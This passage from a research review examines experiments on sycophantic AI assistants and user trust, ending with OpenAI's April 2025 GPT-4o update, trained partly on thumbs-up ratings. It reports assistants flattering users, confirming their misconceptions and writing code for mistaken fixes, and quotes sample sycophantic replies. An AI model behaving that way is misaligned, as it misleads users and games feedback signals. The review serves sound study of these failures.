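The true rule is "even numbers", but the user proposes "up by two". A sycophantic assistant picks an example that matches her proposal, such as 8-10-12. That example is twice as likely under her rule as under the true one, so if she treats it as a fair sample, she should double the odds on her rule. Her confidence rises from 50 percent to 67 percent, then to 80 and 89 percent after two more such examples. An assistant that drew examples from the true rule would have shown her 2-8-14 about half the time, and seeing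 it once would have shown her that her rule was wrong.

Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result. If users choose which rule to propose in proportion to how likely they think it is, and the assistant generates examples from whatever they propose, their beliefs do not change on average. Individual users become surer, but the group gets no closer to the truth. In the puzzle, half the users propose "up by two" and see 8-10-12. The other half propose "even numbers", and half of those also see 8-10-12. The three quarters of users who see 8-10-12 raise their confidence in "up by two" to 67 percent, the other quarter drop it to zero, and the average stays at 50 percent.

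In the experiment, 557 people tried to find the even-numbers rule over three rounds with a version of GPT-5.1. Of those who got random examples of the rule, 29.5 percent found it, compared with 8.4 percent of those whose assistant chose examples to confirm their proposal and 5.9 percent of those who used the default chatbot. The default chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as the sycophantic versions did.

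The experiment did not ask people to rate the assistant, but the dropout figures may indicate how much it appealed to them. In the group with random examples, 16.1 percent of participants did not give a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent in the group whose assistant kept confirming their proposals. People may have been more willing to stay with an assistant that seemed to show they were right, but they may also have left because random examples made the puzzle harder. This is therefore much weaker evidence than Carro's optional questions, though it points the other way, since few people left when the assistant's echo of their proposals looked like new information.

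### Sycophantic help with a technical task

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested a sycophantic chatbot on a task where its replies contained more than agreement. They asked 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty programs that trained prediction models. Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, spending about 15 minutes on each. The order and the pairing of chatbots with programs varied between students.

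Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's likely misconceptions, which another model had inferred from the conversation. The researchers instructed the sycophantic chatbot to go along with these misconceptions. The other chatbot had no special instructions and tended to correct them, often in a friendly way. The researchers varied only agreement, not flattery. They intended the chatbots to behave alike when a student's question contained no mistake.

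The students rated how helpful, reliable and enjoyable the two chatbots were on a scale from 1 to 7. The two chatbots' ratings did not differ significantly, even though the students made almost no progress with the sycophantic one. Carro's participants, by contrast, clearly preferred the assistant that could correct them.

With 24 students, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it does not establish that the ratings were equal. It does suggest that an assistant can correct people without losing much approval. In the policy discussions that Naveed and Fain studied, candour lowered trust and satisfaction by more than 0.6 standard deviations, though their figures came from averages over three conversations. Students rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher on three other measures, which were how far it helped them consider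 alternative ideas, how much they thought their model had improved, and how engaged they felt. These three differences had p-values between 0.02 and 0.04, but the experiment tested eight ratings, so some of them could be due to chance.

The clearest contrast with Carro is that most of the students did not seem to notice the sycophancy. In interviews after the task, only 7 of the 24 described a difference related to it, such as one chatbot being more agreeable or offering fewer alternatives. Five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or tone, and 12 noticed none. Some saw a difference only when the interviewer pressed them, and Bo and colleagues think longer use might have made it more obvious.

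Neither frequent chatbot use nor knowledge of machine learning predicted which students noticed the sycophancy. When asked about chatbots in everyday life, 12 students described a chatbot contradicting itself to agree with them, but eight of them had not identified the same behaviour in the experiment. One student said that agreement made them more suspicious and that they would "rather have the chatbot be rude".

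The task itself probably made the sycophancy hard to notice. When a student proposed a mistaken fix, the sycophantic chatbot wrote code to carry it out. The reply contained no evidence that the student's idea was right, but it looked like help because the student could run the code, adjust it and ask about it. One student spent several rounds fixing errors in code that had nothing to do with the real fault.

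Some students also blamed themselves. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because their questions were uninformed. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open-ended questions. Users who blame themselves for a chatbot's failures have no reason to lower its ratings. Participants in Carro's experiment could not blame themselves as easily, since a question about a month is hard to phrase badly.

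In *Does Sycophancy Change Decisions?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) also studied decisions people make with AI help. Naveed and Fain cite it among studies in which more agreement did not always increase trust or improve outcomes. They say the effect depends on the task and on how the assistant expresses agreement.

One student's session with the less sycophantic chatbot shows how a correction can lower trust. The student believed that the model was not overfitting (learning the quirks of its training data instead of general patterns). The chatbot correctly replied that the model was overfitting, a fault the researchers had planted. The student ignored the suggested fix, still believed that overfitting was not the problem, and gave the chatbot a low reliability score for disagreeing.

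## Praise and agreement varied separately

Carro's sycophantic assistant both praised people and agreed with them, so either habit could have caused the distrust. Sun and Wang varied praise and agreement independently in one experiment with 224 people in the United States. An assistant that changed its opinion to match the user's seemed less sincere than a balanced one when both complimented the user, but more sincere when neither did. Sun and Wang conclude that trust follows the same pattern, though with much less evidence.

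### Four assistants and one topic

Participants discussed self-driving cars. The researchers chose this topic because it divided opinion most evenly of the four they asked 101 other people about, with 45 percent positive, 40 percent negative and 15 percent neutral.

All four assistants ran on GPT-4o and used the same material about the cars. Each began with an overview of benefits and concerns, then asked for the user's opinion. After that, two of the assistants had instructions to emphasise only the benefits to a supporter and only the risks to a sceptic, while the other two kept presenting both sides. One assistant of each kind used a complimentary tone and the other a neutral tone, without praise or emotion. Each participant talked to one assistant, for just under six minutes on average, and each group had about 56 people.

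These extracts come from sample conversations that Sun and Wang published.

| Opinion | Tone | User | Extract from a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting | Complimentary | Sceptic | "You're absolutely spot-on about cybersecurity." |
| Adapting | Neutral | Supporter | "Available data supports your observation." |
| Balanced | Complimentary | Sceptic | "I totally get why it worries you! But here's something interesting to consider" |
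| Balanced | Neutral | Supporter | "The totality of the evidence supports neither complete rejection nor unconditional acceptance" |

The balanced assistants challenged users more than their name suggests. In the samples, they gave the sceptic evidence that the cars are safe and told the supporter about missing regulations, lost jobs and high costs. Either user could have felt contradicted, so these assistants were somewhere between a neutral condition and a challenging one.

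The two tones also differed in more than praise. The instructions for the complimentary tone suggested the phrase "You're absolutely right!", which expresses agreement, even for the assistant meant to stay balanced. The neutral tone was formal as well as free of praise, and the prompts in an earlier version of the paper ruled out even "please" and "thank you". Sun and Wang acknowledge that their neutral condition may mix neutrality with formality. Their complimentary demeanour therefore combines praise, warmth and informal language, any of which could be responsible for the results.

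### How sincere the assistants seemed

After the conversation, participants rated how authentic the assistant seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Adapting | Balanced | Effect of adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 | −0.48 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 | +0.38 |

The last column shows the effect of adapting, which is the adapting assistant's authenticity score minus the balanced assistant's. This effect was 0.86 points lower with compliments than without (−0.48 − 0.38 = −0.86). That difference is the interaction, and it would be zero if tone made no difference to how people judged agreement. The columns give the same result, since compliments lowered the adapting assistant's score by 0.54 points and raised the balanced assistant's by 0.32 (−0.54 − 0.32 = −0.86).

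Averaged over both tones, adapting made almost no difference (3.82 compared with 3.87). Sun and Wang had predicted that it would make the assistant seem less authentic, but the results did not support this. An experiment with only one tone could have found an effect in either direction, depending on the tone.

The interaction has a p-value of 0.033. Its 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from about −1.7 to −0.1, so the true interaction could be twice as large as the estimate or close to zero. Its partial eta squared is 0.02, so it accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in authenticity ratings that the other factors leave unexplained. Even if the estimate is exactly right, a repeat of the experiment with the same number of people would have less than a 60 percent chance of finding a significant interaction.

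The separate comparisons within each tone provide weaker evidence still. Sun and Wang write that when both assistants were complimentary, people found the balanced one significantly more authentic than the adapting one. The published averages and standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.09 for that comparison and 0.19 for the neutral tone, where the difference ran the other way. The experiment gives some evidence that tone changes the effect of agreement, but it does not establish that agreement lowers ratings of a complimentary assistant or raises those of a neutral one.

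Some of the published figures also conflict. The paper reports an average authenticity rating of 4.25 across all participants, which is higher than the average in any of the four groups. The researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, but that would not normally produce such a gap.

The small gap in how complimentary participants found the two tones has a similar problem. It was 0.16 points, compared with 0.70 in an earlier test of the same assistants on 98 other people. Sun and Wang report a p-value of 0.012, but with their standard errors, a gap of 0.16 would give a p-value of about 0.3. A gap of about 0.4 would fit the reported p-value, so one of the published averages may be a misprint.

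If the gap really was as small as 0.16, the experiment is weak evidence about heavy flattery, which might damage authenticity much more. Participants also perceived only a modest difference in agreement. They scored the adapting assistants 4.58 and the balanced ones 4.01 for shifting towards the user's opinion, although the balanced ones were not supposed to shift at all.

The interaction runs in the same direction as in Cheng and colleagues' written dilemmas, where a warm style removed nearly all of the sycophantic assistant's advantage in moral trust. The interaction may also help explain a result from Rehani and colleagues, who dropped statements about sincerity and naturalness while developing their sycophancy scale, partly because people's answers to them did not relate consistently to the other signs of sycophancy. Such inconsistency would be expected if agreement can make a chatbot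 seem either more or less sincere.

### Three routes to trust

Sun and Wang proposed that an assistant's manner affects trust through three impressions it leaves on the user.

Psychological reactance is the irritation and resistance people feel when someone seems to be pushing them towards a view. The researchers measured it by asking participants about feelings such as annoyance and whether they looked for flaws in the replies. On a scale from 1 to 7, reactance was low on average with both kinds of assistant, at 2.09 for the adapting ones, which agreed with users, and 2.75 for the balanced ones. Compliments had no significant effect on reactance.

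Social presence, the sense of dealing with someone rather than something, averaged 4.10 with the complimentary assistants and 3.56 with the neutral ones.

Perceived authenticity is the remaining route. It depended on the combination of agreement and tone, as the interaction shows.

The researchers then estimated how much each impression contributed to three outcomes, also measured on seven-point scales. Performance trust covered reliability and expertise. Emotional trust covered feelings of care and attachment, such as whether people would feel a personal loss if they could no longer use the assistant. The third outcome was how strongly people intended to keep using the assistant and recommend it. The table gives the estimates in scale points, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

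| Route | Performance trust | Emotional trust | Intention to use and recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting lowers reactance | 0.25 [0.08, 0.42] | −0.01 [−0.07, 0.04] | 0.15 [0.05, 0.28] |
| Compliments raise social presence | 0.16 [0.03, 0.32] | 0.27 [0.06, 0.50] | 0.17 [0.03, 0.36] |
| Compliments change the effect of adapting on authenticity | −0.16 [−0.37, −0.01] | −0.14 [−0.20, −0.05] | −0.12 [−0.24, −0.05] |

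Each of these numbers is an indirect effect, which is the product of two other numbers. For example, compliments raised social presence by 0.54 points, and people who reported one more point of social presence also reported about 0.3 points more performance trust, so the indirect effect is 0.16. The last row instead gives the indirect effect of adapting, through authenticity, in the complimentary tone minus the same effect in the neutral tone.

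Sun and Wang write that reactance links adapting to all three outcomes. But for emotional trust, the estimate is almost exactly zero and the interval includes zero. Users seem to have found the assistant more competent when it didn't argue with them, but not to have become more attached to it. Compliments, by contrast, contributed most to emotional trust.

In the last row, the intervals for emotional trust and intention are much narrower than the paper's standard errors for them imply. Intervals that matched the standard errors would probably include zero. The interval for performance trust has the expected width but only just excludes zero.

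### Whether flattery and agreement together lower trust

Sun and Wang conclude that "complimentary LLMs lose authenticity and trust when they adapt their stances". The direct test would be to compare average trust in the four groups, but they do not report those averages or a test for an interaction in trust itself. Their evidence is the indirect effect through authenticity.

An indirect effect can be negative while total trust rises, if adapting gains more trust through another route. The paper's estimates suggest that this could have happened. Dividing −0.16 by −0.86 gives about 0.19 points of performance trust for each point of authenticity. Adapting, rather than staying balanced, lowered the complimentary assistant's authenticity by 0.48 points, and so its performance trust by about 0.09 points. But adapting also reduced reactance, which raised performance trust by about 0.25 points.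 Together, the two effects would raise the assistant's performance trust by about 0.16 points.

This sum is rough because the two estimates come from separate analyses, and they overlap if people who feel irritated also tend to call an assistant insincere. The gain from lower reactance is also an average over both tones, and adapting may affect trust in other ways. For emotional trust, the same sum is slightly negative, about −0.09 points. The published results therefore neither confirm nor refute the headline claim, which looks more plausible for attachment to the assistant than for belief in its competence.

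The mediation analysis behind these estimates has a more basic limitation. Sun and Wang randomly assigned the assistant's opinions and tone, so they can say that these affected how authentic it seemed. But because they did not randomly assign how authentic it seemed, the link from authenticity to trust is only a correlation between answers that the same people gave in the same questionnaire.

As in the three-week experiment, people who liked the assistant for some other reason may have scored it higher on everything. The analysis would then multiply the resulting correlation by the real effect of the assistant's manner on authenticity, producing an indirect effect on trust that doesn't exist. The cause could also run the other way if people who catch the assistant in a mistake trust it less and then decide that its compliments were insincere. The researchers adjusted for familiarity with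 chatbots, attitude to AI and interest in self-driving cars, but these adjustments can't rule out either possibility. A narrow confidence interval can't either, because it accounts only for chance.

A better test would change users' suspicions while keeping the assistant the same. Ibrahim and colleagues did this by placing warning labels above a chat, and both moral trust and performance trust fell. This is good evidence that suspicion of an assistant's agreement lowers trust a little. It does not show whether compliments arouse that suspicion, which Sun and Wang's experiment was designed to examine.

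### Intention to use the assistant again

The results for return intention have the same gaps. The questions covered both continued use and willingness to recommend the assistant, and answers averaged 4.36 out of 7 across the whole experiment. Sun and Wang do not report which of the four assistants people most wanted to use again.

Adapting had a positive indirect effect of 0.15 points through lower reactance, and compliments had one of 0.17 points through greater social presence. But the effect of adapting through authenticity was 0.12 points lower with compliments than without. All three figures are less than a tenth of a standard deviation because individual answers varied widely.

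Even a comparison of all the adapting assistants with all the balanced ones would probably have missed a difference in intention smaller than about 0.6 points. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take a much larger sample. A company could not tell from these results whether a flattering assistant would attract or lose users.

### What participants wrote about a "yes man"

The researchers also asked participants for their thoughts on the assistant. In the group whose assistant both adapted and paid compliments, 26 people expressed scepticism, nearly half if the groups were of equal size. One called the assistant "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. These comments support the direction of the authenticity result. They also suggest that many participants noticed the sycophancy, even though the average difference in perceived tone was small.

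Ten participants complained about the quality of the arguments. One said the assistant "didn't really add much information to support my arguments or counter them". The assistant in Carro's experiment had a similar problem, since it repeated people's guesses back to them. Some of the distrust may therefore have been a reaction to an unhelpful conversation, and a more informative sycophant could have avoided it.

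Six people appreciated an assistant's agreement because they thought their arguments deserved it. One, who had talked to the neutral-toned adapting assistant, denied that it was programmed to agree and said, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". Another thought it was fine for an AI to adjust its view if the user's arguments were valid.

According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), a news article about the experiment, the chatbot's changes of opinion became "much less noticeable" without compliments. The published results do not establish this, because the paper reports participants' ratings of how far the assistant's opinions had moved towards theirs only for both tones combined. The comment about making good points suggests a different explanation: some people noticed the agreement and attributed it to their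 own arguments. A formal tone may encourage this by making agreement look like a judgement of the argument rather than a favour to the person.

People did not mind compliments from an assistant that kept to its balanced view. Thirteen participants liked hearing other viewpoints from an assistant that also acknowledged their own, and one was glad that it had "validated my side" while giving her more to think about. These comments fit the higher authenticity score that the balanced assistant received when it paid compliments. But Sun and Wang chose the comments to illustrate themes, and they warn against treating them as evidence of systematic differences between the groups.

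### An opinion that visibly changed

Each assistant presented both sides before it knew the user's opinion, so an attentive user could notice an adapting assistant drop one side. In ordinary use, people often give their opinion in the first message, and if the assistant agrees immediately, they have no earlier position to compare with its answer. The loss of authenticity in this experiment may partly reflect a visible change of position that would not occur in many everyday conversations with a sycophantic chatbot.

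*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots that reinforced people's opinions, opposed them or gave a balanced view. Two participants, 7 percent of those who used the opposing chatbot, thought it was less reliable because it sometimes changed its position. One complained that "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once".

However, a visible change of position cannot by itself explain Sun and Wang's result. The neutral adapting assistant had the same instructions to change sides, yet it scored highest of the four on authenticity. Perhaps people accept a change of mind from an assistant that seems to be weighing their arguments, but distrust it from one that also praises them heavily. Testing this would require two more assistants, one complimentary and one neutral, that agreed with the user from the first reply.

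The comparison of opinionated chatbots also gives some reason to doubt that balanced views generally provoke resistance. Trust averaged 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the reinforcing one and 4.56 for the opposing one. The opposing chatbot scored significantly lower than each of the other two, which were not reported to differ significantly from each other. If balance had irritated people much, the balanced chatbot should have scored lower than the reinforcing one. Sun and Wang's balanced assistants may have caused more reactance because they answered each opinion with the case against it.

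Sun and Wang caution that self-driving cars are less tied to political beliefs than many subjects, and that their findings may not extend to more divisive ones. Someone who cares little about the cars can easily find a flattering assistant amusing or irritating. The same person might be slower to question an assistant's sincerity when it takes her side on abortion or in a quarrel with her brother, because she would have more reason to want its agreement to be sincere.

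## Five degrees of validation, from critical to effusive

Sun and Wang compared only two levels of praise and two of agreement, so their experiment could not show how much validation is too much. Yu and Rau had people judge replies at five levels of validation and found that trust peaks at moderate validation.

Of the 1,003 participants, 501 read about personal conflicts and 502 about conflicts at work. Both settings included relationship conflicts, which concern how people treat one another, and task conflicts, which concern how to get something done.

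### The five levels

Suppose a user writes that a colleague presented his slides to the department without mentioning him. He emailed everyone who attended to say the slides were his, and she now avoids him. Here are invented replies at each level.

| Level | Reply |
|---|---|
| Critical | She should have credited you, but correcting her in front of the whole department was a poor way to fix it. I'd apologise for the email. |
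| Neutral | She left your name out, and you corrected that by email. You may see this as setting the record straight, and she may see it as a public rebuke. |
| Affirmative | It's frustrating to watch someone present your work, and wanting credit is reasonable. The email may have embarrassed her, though, so a private word could help. |
| Sycophantic | You were right to send that email. You did the work, and she has no reason to be upset about the truth. |
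| Hyper-sycophantic | You were completely right, and it took real courage! Your department is lucky to have someone so talented. She is obviously threatened by you. |

The affirmative reply is kind to the user but still mentions the colleague's embarrassment. The sycophantic reply leaves that out, so it contains less advice as well as more agreement. The top level adds praise. The levels are ordered, but they don't always differ in the same way.

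### Whether readers could tell the levels apart

Yu and Rau measured perceived sycophancy by averaging each reader's agreement with six statements, such as the one about over-validating "my perspective". Combining the six into one score is reasonable because the answers rose and fell together. A single underlying factor accounted for 72 percent of their variation, and Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent the answers are with one another, was 0.94 out of a maximum of 1.

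In both settings, readers perceived more sycophancy as the intended level rose, especially between the affirmative and sycophantic replies. In the invented example, the sycophantic reply is the first to leave out the colleague's side. Readers evidently did not treat all kindness as sycophancy, which is useful for a company that wants its assistant to acknowledge feelings without seeming to flatter.

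A single score cannot show which part of a reply people object to. Rehani and colleagues built their scale from eight statements, including "Showed excessive flattery" and "Was enthusiastic about the conversation". Their overall sycophancy score had almost no relation to trust (correlations of −0.08 and −0.11), although flattery was associated with lower trust and excitement with higher trust. If Yu and Rau's effusive replies were both more flattering and more excited, the two qualities could have affected trust in opposite ways without the single score showing it.

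Four language models also rated the replies on the six statements. They reproduced the order of the levels, but their scores were calibrated differently from people's. A developer could use a model to check whether a new version of an assistant is more sycophantic than the last one, but a 5 from the model may not mean the same as a 5 from a person.

### How trust, competence and warmth changed

Trust and perceived competence both rose from the critical level to the neutral or affirmative one, then fell at the sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic levels. The fall was clearest in work scenarios and task conflicts, and milder in some personal conflicts about relationships.

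Perceived warmth was lowest for critical replies and usually peaked at the affirmative level. Flattery beyond that level generally made the assistant seem less warm, except in personal conflicts about relationships, where warmth rose again at the top level. Yu and Rau suggest that people in such conflicts may take strong validation as emotional support even when it is sycophantic.

The article describes these curves without giving the average score at each level, but its F statistics limit how far apart the averages can be. Each F statistic compares the variation between levels with the variation within them. For trust, F is 61.3, which implies that the standard deviation of the five averages is about 0.16 times the standard deviation of individual ratings within a level. The highest and lowest averages must therefore be between 0.3 and 0.5 within-level standard deviations apart. The table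 gives the same estimate for each rating.

| Rating | F statistic | Estimated gap between highest and lowest level, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived sycophancy | 749.0 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| Warmth | 141.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 61.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Competence | 52.0 | 0.3 to 0.45 |

These estimates assume that each reader rated ten replies, two at each level. The published degrees of freedom (9,009) match that design if everyone read five replies to a relationship conflict and five to a task conflict.

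Averaged over all the conflicts, trust therefore drops by at most about half a standard deviation from its peak to the hyper-sycophantic level. The drop could be larger for work conflicts alone. This standard deviation excludes stable differences between readers, some of whom trust every chatbot more than others do, so the gaps would look smaller in the Cohen's d used for most of the earlier experiments. Readers saw large differences in sycophancy, but their trust varied only a little more than a quarter as much.

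The fall is unlikely to be due to chance in which readers were sampled. With about 2,000 ratings at each level, even a difference of 0.06 standard deviations would be statistically significant. But a large sample of readers does not correct for quirks in the replies. If one sycophantic reply gave clumsy advice, readers would rate it lower for that reason, however many of them there were.

Yu and Rau report that trust was lower at both ends than in the middle. They do not state whether readers trusted an effusive reply more or less than a critical one, and the statistics do not show it either. Cheng and colleagues compared assistants near those two ends, so comparing trust at the two ends would best connect the studies.

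### Why the choice of levels can decide the result

An experiment with only two assistants measures only two points on the curve. Suppose average trust on a seven-point scale is 4.5 for critical replies, 4.9 for neutral, 5.0 for affirmative, 4.8 for sycophantic and 4.5 for hyper-sycophantic. These numbers are invented. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.25, the gap between the highest and lowest averages is 0.4 standard deviations. Suppose also that three research teams each assign 400 people to one assistant and 400 to another.

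| Comparison | Difference in trust | 95 percent interval | What the team would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic minus critical | +0.3 | 0.13 to 0.47 | Sycophancy raises trust |
| Sycophantic minus neutral | −0.1 | −0.27 to 0.07 | No significant effect |
| Hyper-sycophantic minus affirmative | −0.5 | −0.67 to −0.33 | Sycophancy lowers trust |

All three teams would be right about the assistants they tested. A fourth team that compared only the two extremes would find no difference and might conclude that people don't care about sycophancy. Even a team that tested all five levels could miss the pattern if it fitted a straight line, because the best line through these averages falls by only 0.01 points per level.

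The first row fits the live conversations in which Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with a disapproving one. The experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues are harder to place. Over three weeks, their participants found a sycophantic assistant more helpful than a neutral one, but on the invented curve it would do slightly worse. Perhaps their sycophantic assistant was closer to Yu and Rau's affirmative level, or perhaps helpfulness follows a different curve from trust.

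That flexibility weakens the inverted U as an explanation, because the curve can fit almost any result if researchers place an assistant on it after seeing its ratings. They could avoid this by having users score both assistants for perceived sycophancy on the same scale, then predicting the difference in trust before measuring it.

Commercial models are hard to place on the curve for the same reason. Yu and Rau had ten language models reply to real conflicts and then score one another's replies. The most sycophantic, GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8, averaged just above 4.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest. Without a way to convert models' scores to people's, we cannot tell whether 4.3 falls before or after the peak in trust. The models validated users more in personal conflicts than in work conflicts. Readers also seemed to tolerate more validation in personal conflicts,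 so the difference may partly reflect tuning on human ratings, though the study did not test this.

### What a questionnaire leaves out

Readers judged prepared replies to other people's problems, so they may have minded the flattery more than the person being flattered would. They also could not argue with the replies. In a live conversation, an assistant might concede a little at a time, so that no single reply looked effusive.

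Each reader probably saw ten replies and could compare them, which may also have made trust fall more steeply than it would in ordinary use. The comparison could have made the critical replies seem harsher too. Yu and Rau could check for this by analysing only the first reply each person read, provided that the order was random. About 200 people would then have rated each level, enough to detect a large fall in trust but not a small one.

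Language models helped write the replies, and experts tested the replies before the experiment. This gave the researchers control over the level of validation, but a reply written to be "hyper-sycophantic" may be cruder than anything a commercial assistant would produce. Yu and Rau also did not control how serious the conflicts were, and readers might welcome strong validation after a betrayal but find it absurd after a dispute about slides.

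The reported ratings cover sycophancy, trust, competence and warmth, but not whether people would use the assistant again. The level of validation people trust most may not be the one they are most likely to return to. In personal conflicts about relationships, warmth was still rising at the most effusive level while trust was below its peak, and a user who wants comfort might return for the warmth.

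### Other experiments with several strengths

Kirk and colleagues' trial of relationship-seeking chatbots is the closest comparison. Each participant chatted with only one of five versions, with about 400 people per version, so the results don't depend on imagined conflicts or on the contrast between neighbouring replies.

Participants found the moderately relationship-seeking version the most engaging and likeable, and liked the strongest version less. Their intention to seek AI companionship in the future also peaked at moderate strength. The share who chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, a small behavioural measure of attachment, peaked there too. Overall, 44 percent of participants chose to spend the extra time.

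This is good evidence that a chatbot can be too friendly, but weaker evidence about sycophancy. It extends the inverted U to live use and to something close to return intention. Stronger relationship-seeking did make the model more sycophantic, with scores on sycophancy tests rising from 36.9 to 88.6 percent across a slightly wider range of strengths than the trial used. But Kirk and colleagues suspect that the strongest version's claims to feelings and experiences made people uncomfortable, much as a nearly human robot can. Helpfulness ratings were also about the same for relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, whereas Yu and Rau's readers thought an assistant less competent when it became effusive.

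*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* provides evidence about the falling side of the curve. Its 1,500 participants made choices such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, some after chatting with an ordinary model and some with a more sycophantic version. The ordinary model was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely.

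Users rated the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again when their answers had consequences, although the evidence for this was weak (p < 0.10). The economists suggest that existing models may already be close to the "bliss point", the amount of validation users like best.

The result fits an inverted U, but testing only two strengths of sycophancy isn't enough to locate a peak. The economists also sent their opening messages to 102 other models and found that the ordinary version was about as sycophantic as the average model, while the sycophantic version was far more sycophantic than what companies were offering. A much smaller increase might still have pleased users. Kirk and colleagues' figures are consistent with that possibility, at least for friendliness, since the median model of 2025 was a little below the strength that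 people liked best.

Naveed and Fain instead found a plateau at levels of validation above the default chatbot's, but their groups were too small to tell a plateau from the slight decline in Yu and Rau's data.

Yu and Rau's top levels combined unreserved agreement with flattery, so it is unclear which of the two caused the fall in trust. A further experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology may help to show this. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, the researchers are varying "numerical" sycophancy, which moves an answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief, and "verbal" sycophancy, which consists of flattery and reassurance. They also ask users how confident they were at the start and how far they recognise the sycophancy. If trust fell under only one type, that would show whether people were reacting to what the assistant concluded or to how it spoke.

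## Ratings and return visits in deployed chatbots

Companies can observe whether people click thumbs up and whether they open the chatbot again the next day, while most experiments only ask people about this. Real ratings mostly match the laboratory findings, in that users tend to approve of replies that side with them. There is much less evidence on real return visits. It comes mainly from a test at OpenAI that employees described to journalists, in which the winning version differed from its rivals in other ways besides sycophancy.

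### Choices between two replies

Developers tune models on large sets of human choices between two replies to the same message. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 such choices, which crowdworkers had made for Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and the researchers estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the features that raised this chance most, but no feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen.

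The crowdworkers were only imagining themselves as the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta compared the crowdworkers' choices with two other sets, one from real users (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). A language model scored each reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The table shows, in percent, how the replies people preferred compared with the ones they rejected.

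| Data | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site that compares models | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, for a project on differing values | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 |

Chatbot Arena users chose the more agreeable reply in 59 percent of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. Much of this preference is harmless, because a good reply to a correct claim usually agrees with it. But when Arena users made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader judged invalid, the more agreeable reply won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. This margin was 3.4 points among the crowdworkers and −2.3 points in Community Alignment.

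The Arena margin may come from little more than 100 comparisons, which would give a 95 percent interval from roughly 10 to 37 points. The site also usually compares two different models, so the more agreeable reply may have been better in other ways. Still, the pattern fits the experiments on personal conflicts. People seem to like agreement most when the quarrel is their own, so a company that relies on crowdworkers' choices could underestimate how much its users like agreement.

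### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. During training, reward signals score a model's replies, and the model learns to write more of the kind that score highly. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal,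 which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before the release, a small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. OpenAI's tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

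OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train the update and then to help evaluate it. A model trained to earn thumbs up will probably get more of them even if it has become worse in other ways, so the ratings were likely to look good in the evaluation. Return visits are more informative because OpenAI does not mention using them as a training reward.

### Whether the test users came back

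*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the April update and A/B tested a handful. The version that stood out came to be known among employees as HH. According to four of them, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

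This is the best public evidence that people who say in experiments that they would return to a chatbot actually do so. But the engineers had also tried to improve HH's memory, science, coding and intuition, and users may have returned for any of those. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too validating and too eager to keep conversations going. A chatbot that ends every answer with an offer to do more could bring people back even if they don't enjoy the praise.

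The test also did not compare a sycophantic assistant with a candid one. OpenAI compared HH with other candidates for the same update, and after withdrawing HH it went back to a March version called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates, including GG, as "too sycophant-y and annoying". At most, the test suggests that people return more often to a very sycophantic chatbot than to a fairly sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain found no gain in ratings from such an increase, but a company can detect much smaller effects than their study could. If half of users return on a given day, a test with 100,000 people in each group would usually detect a difference of three quarters of a percentage point.

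The two accounts of the testers' warning differ slightly. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the newspaper that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

### How a popular update caused a backlash

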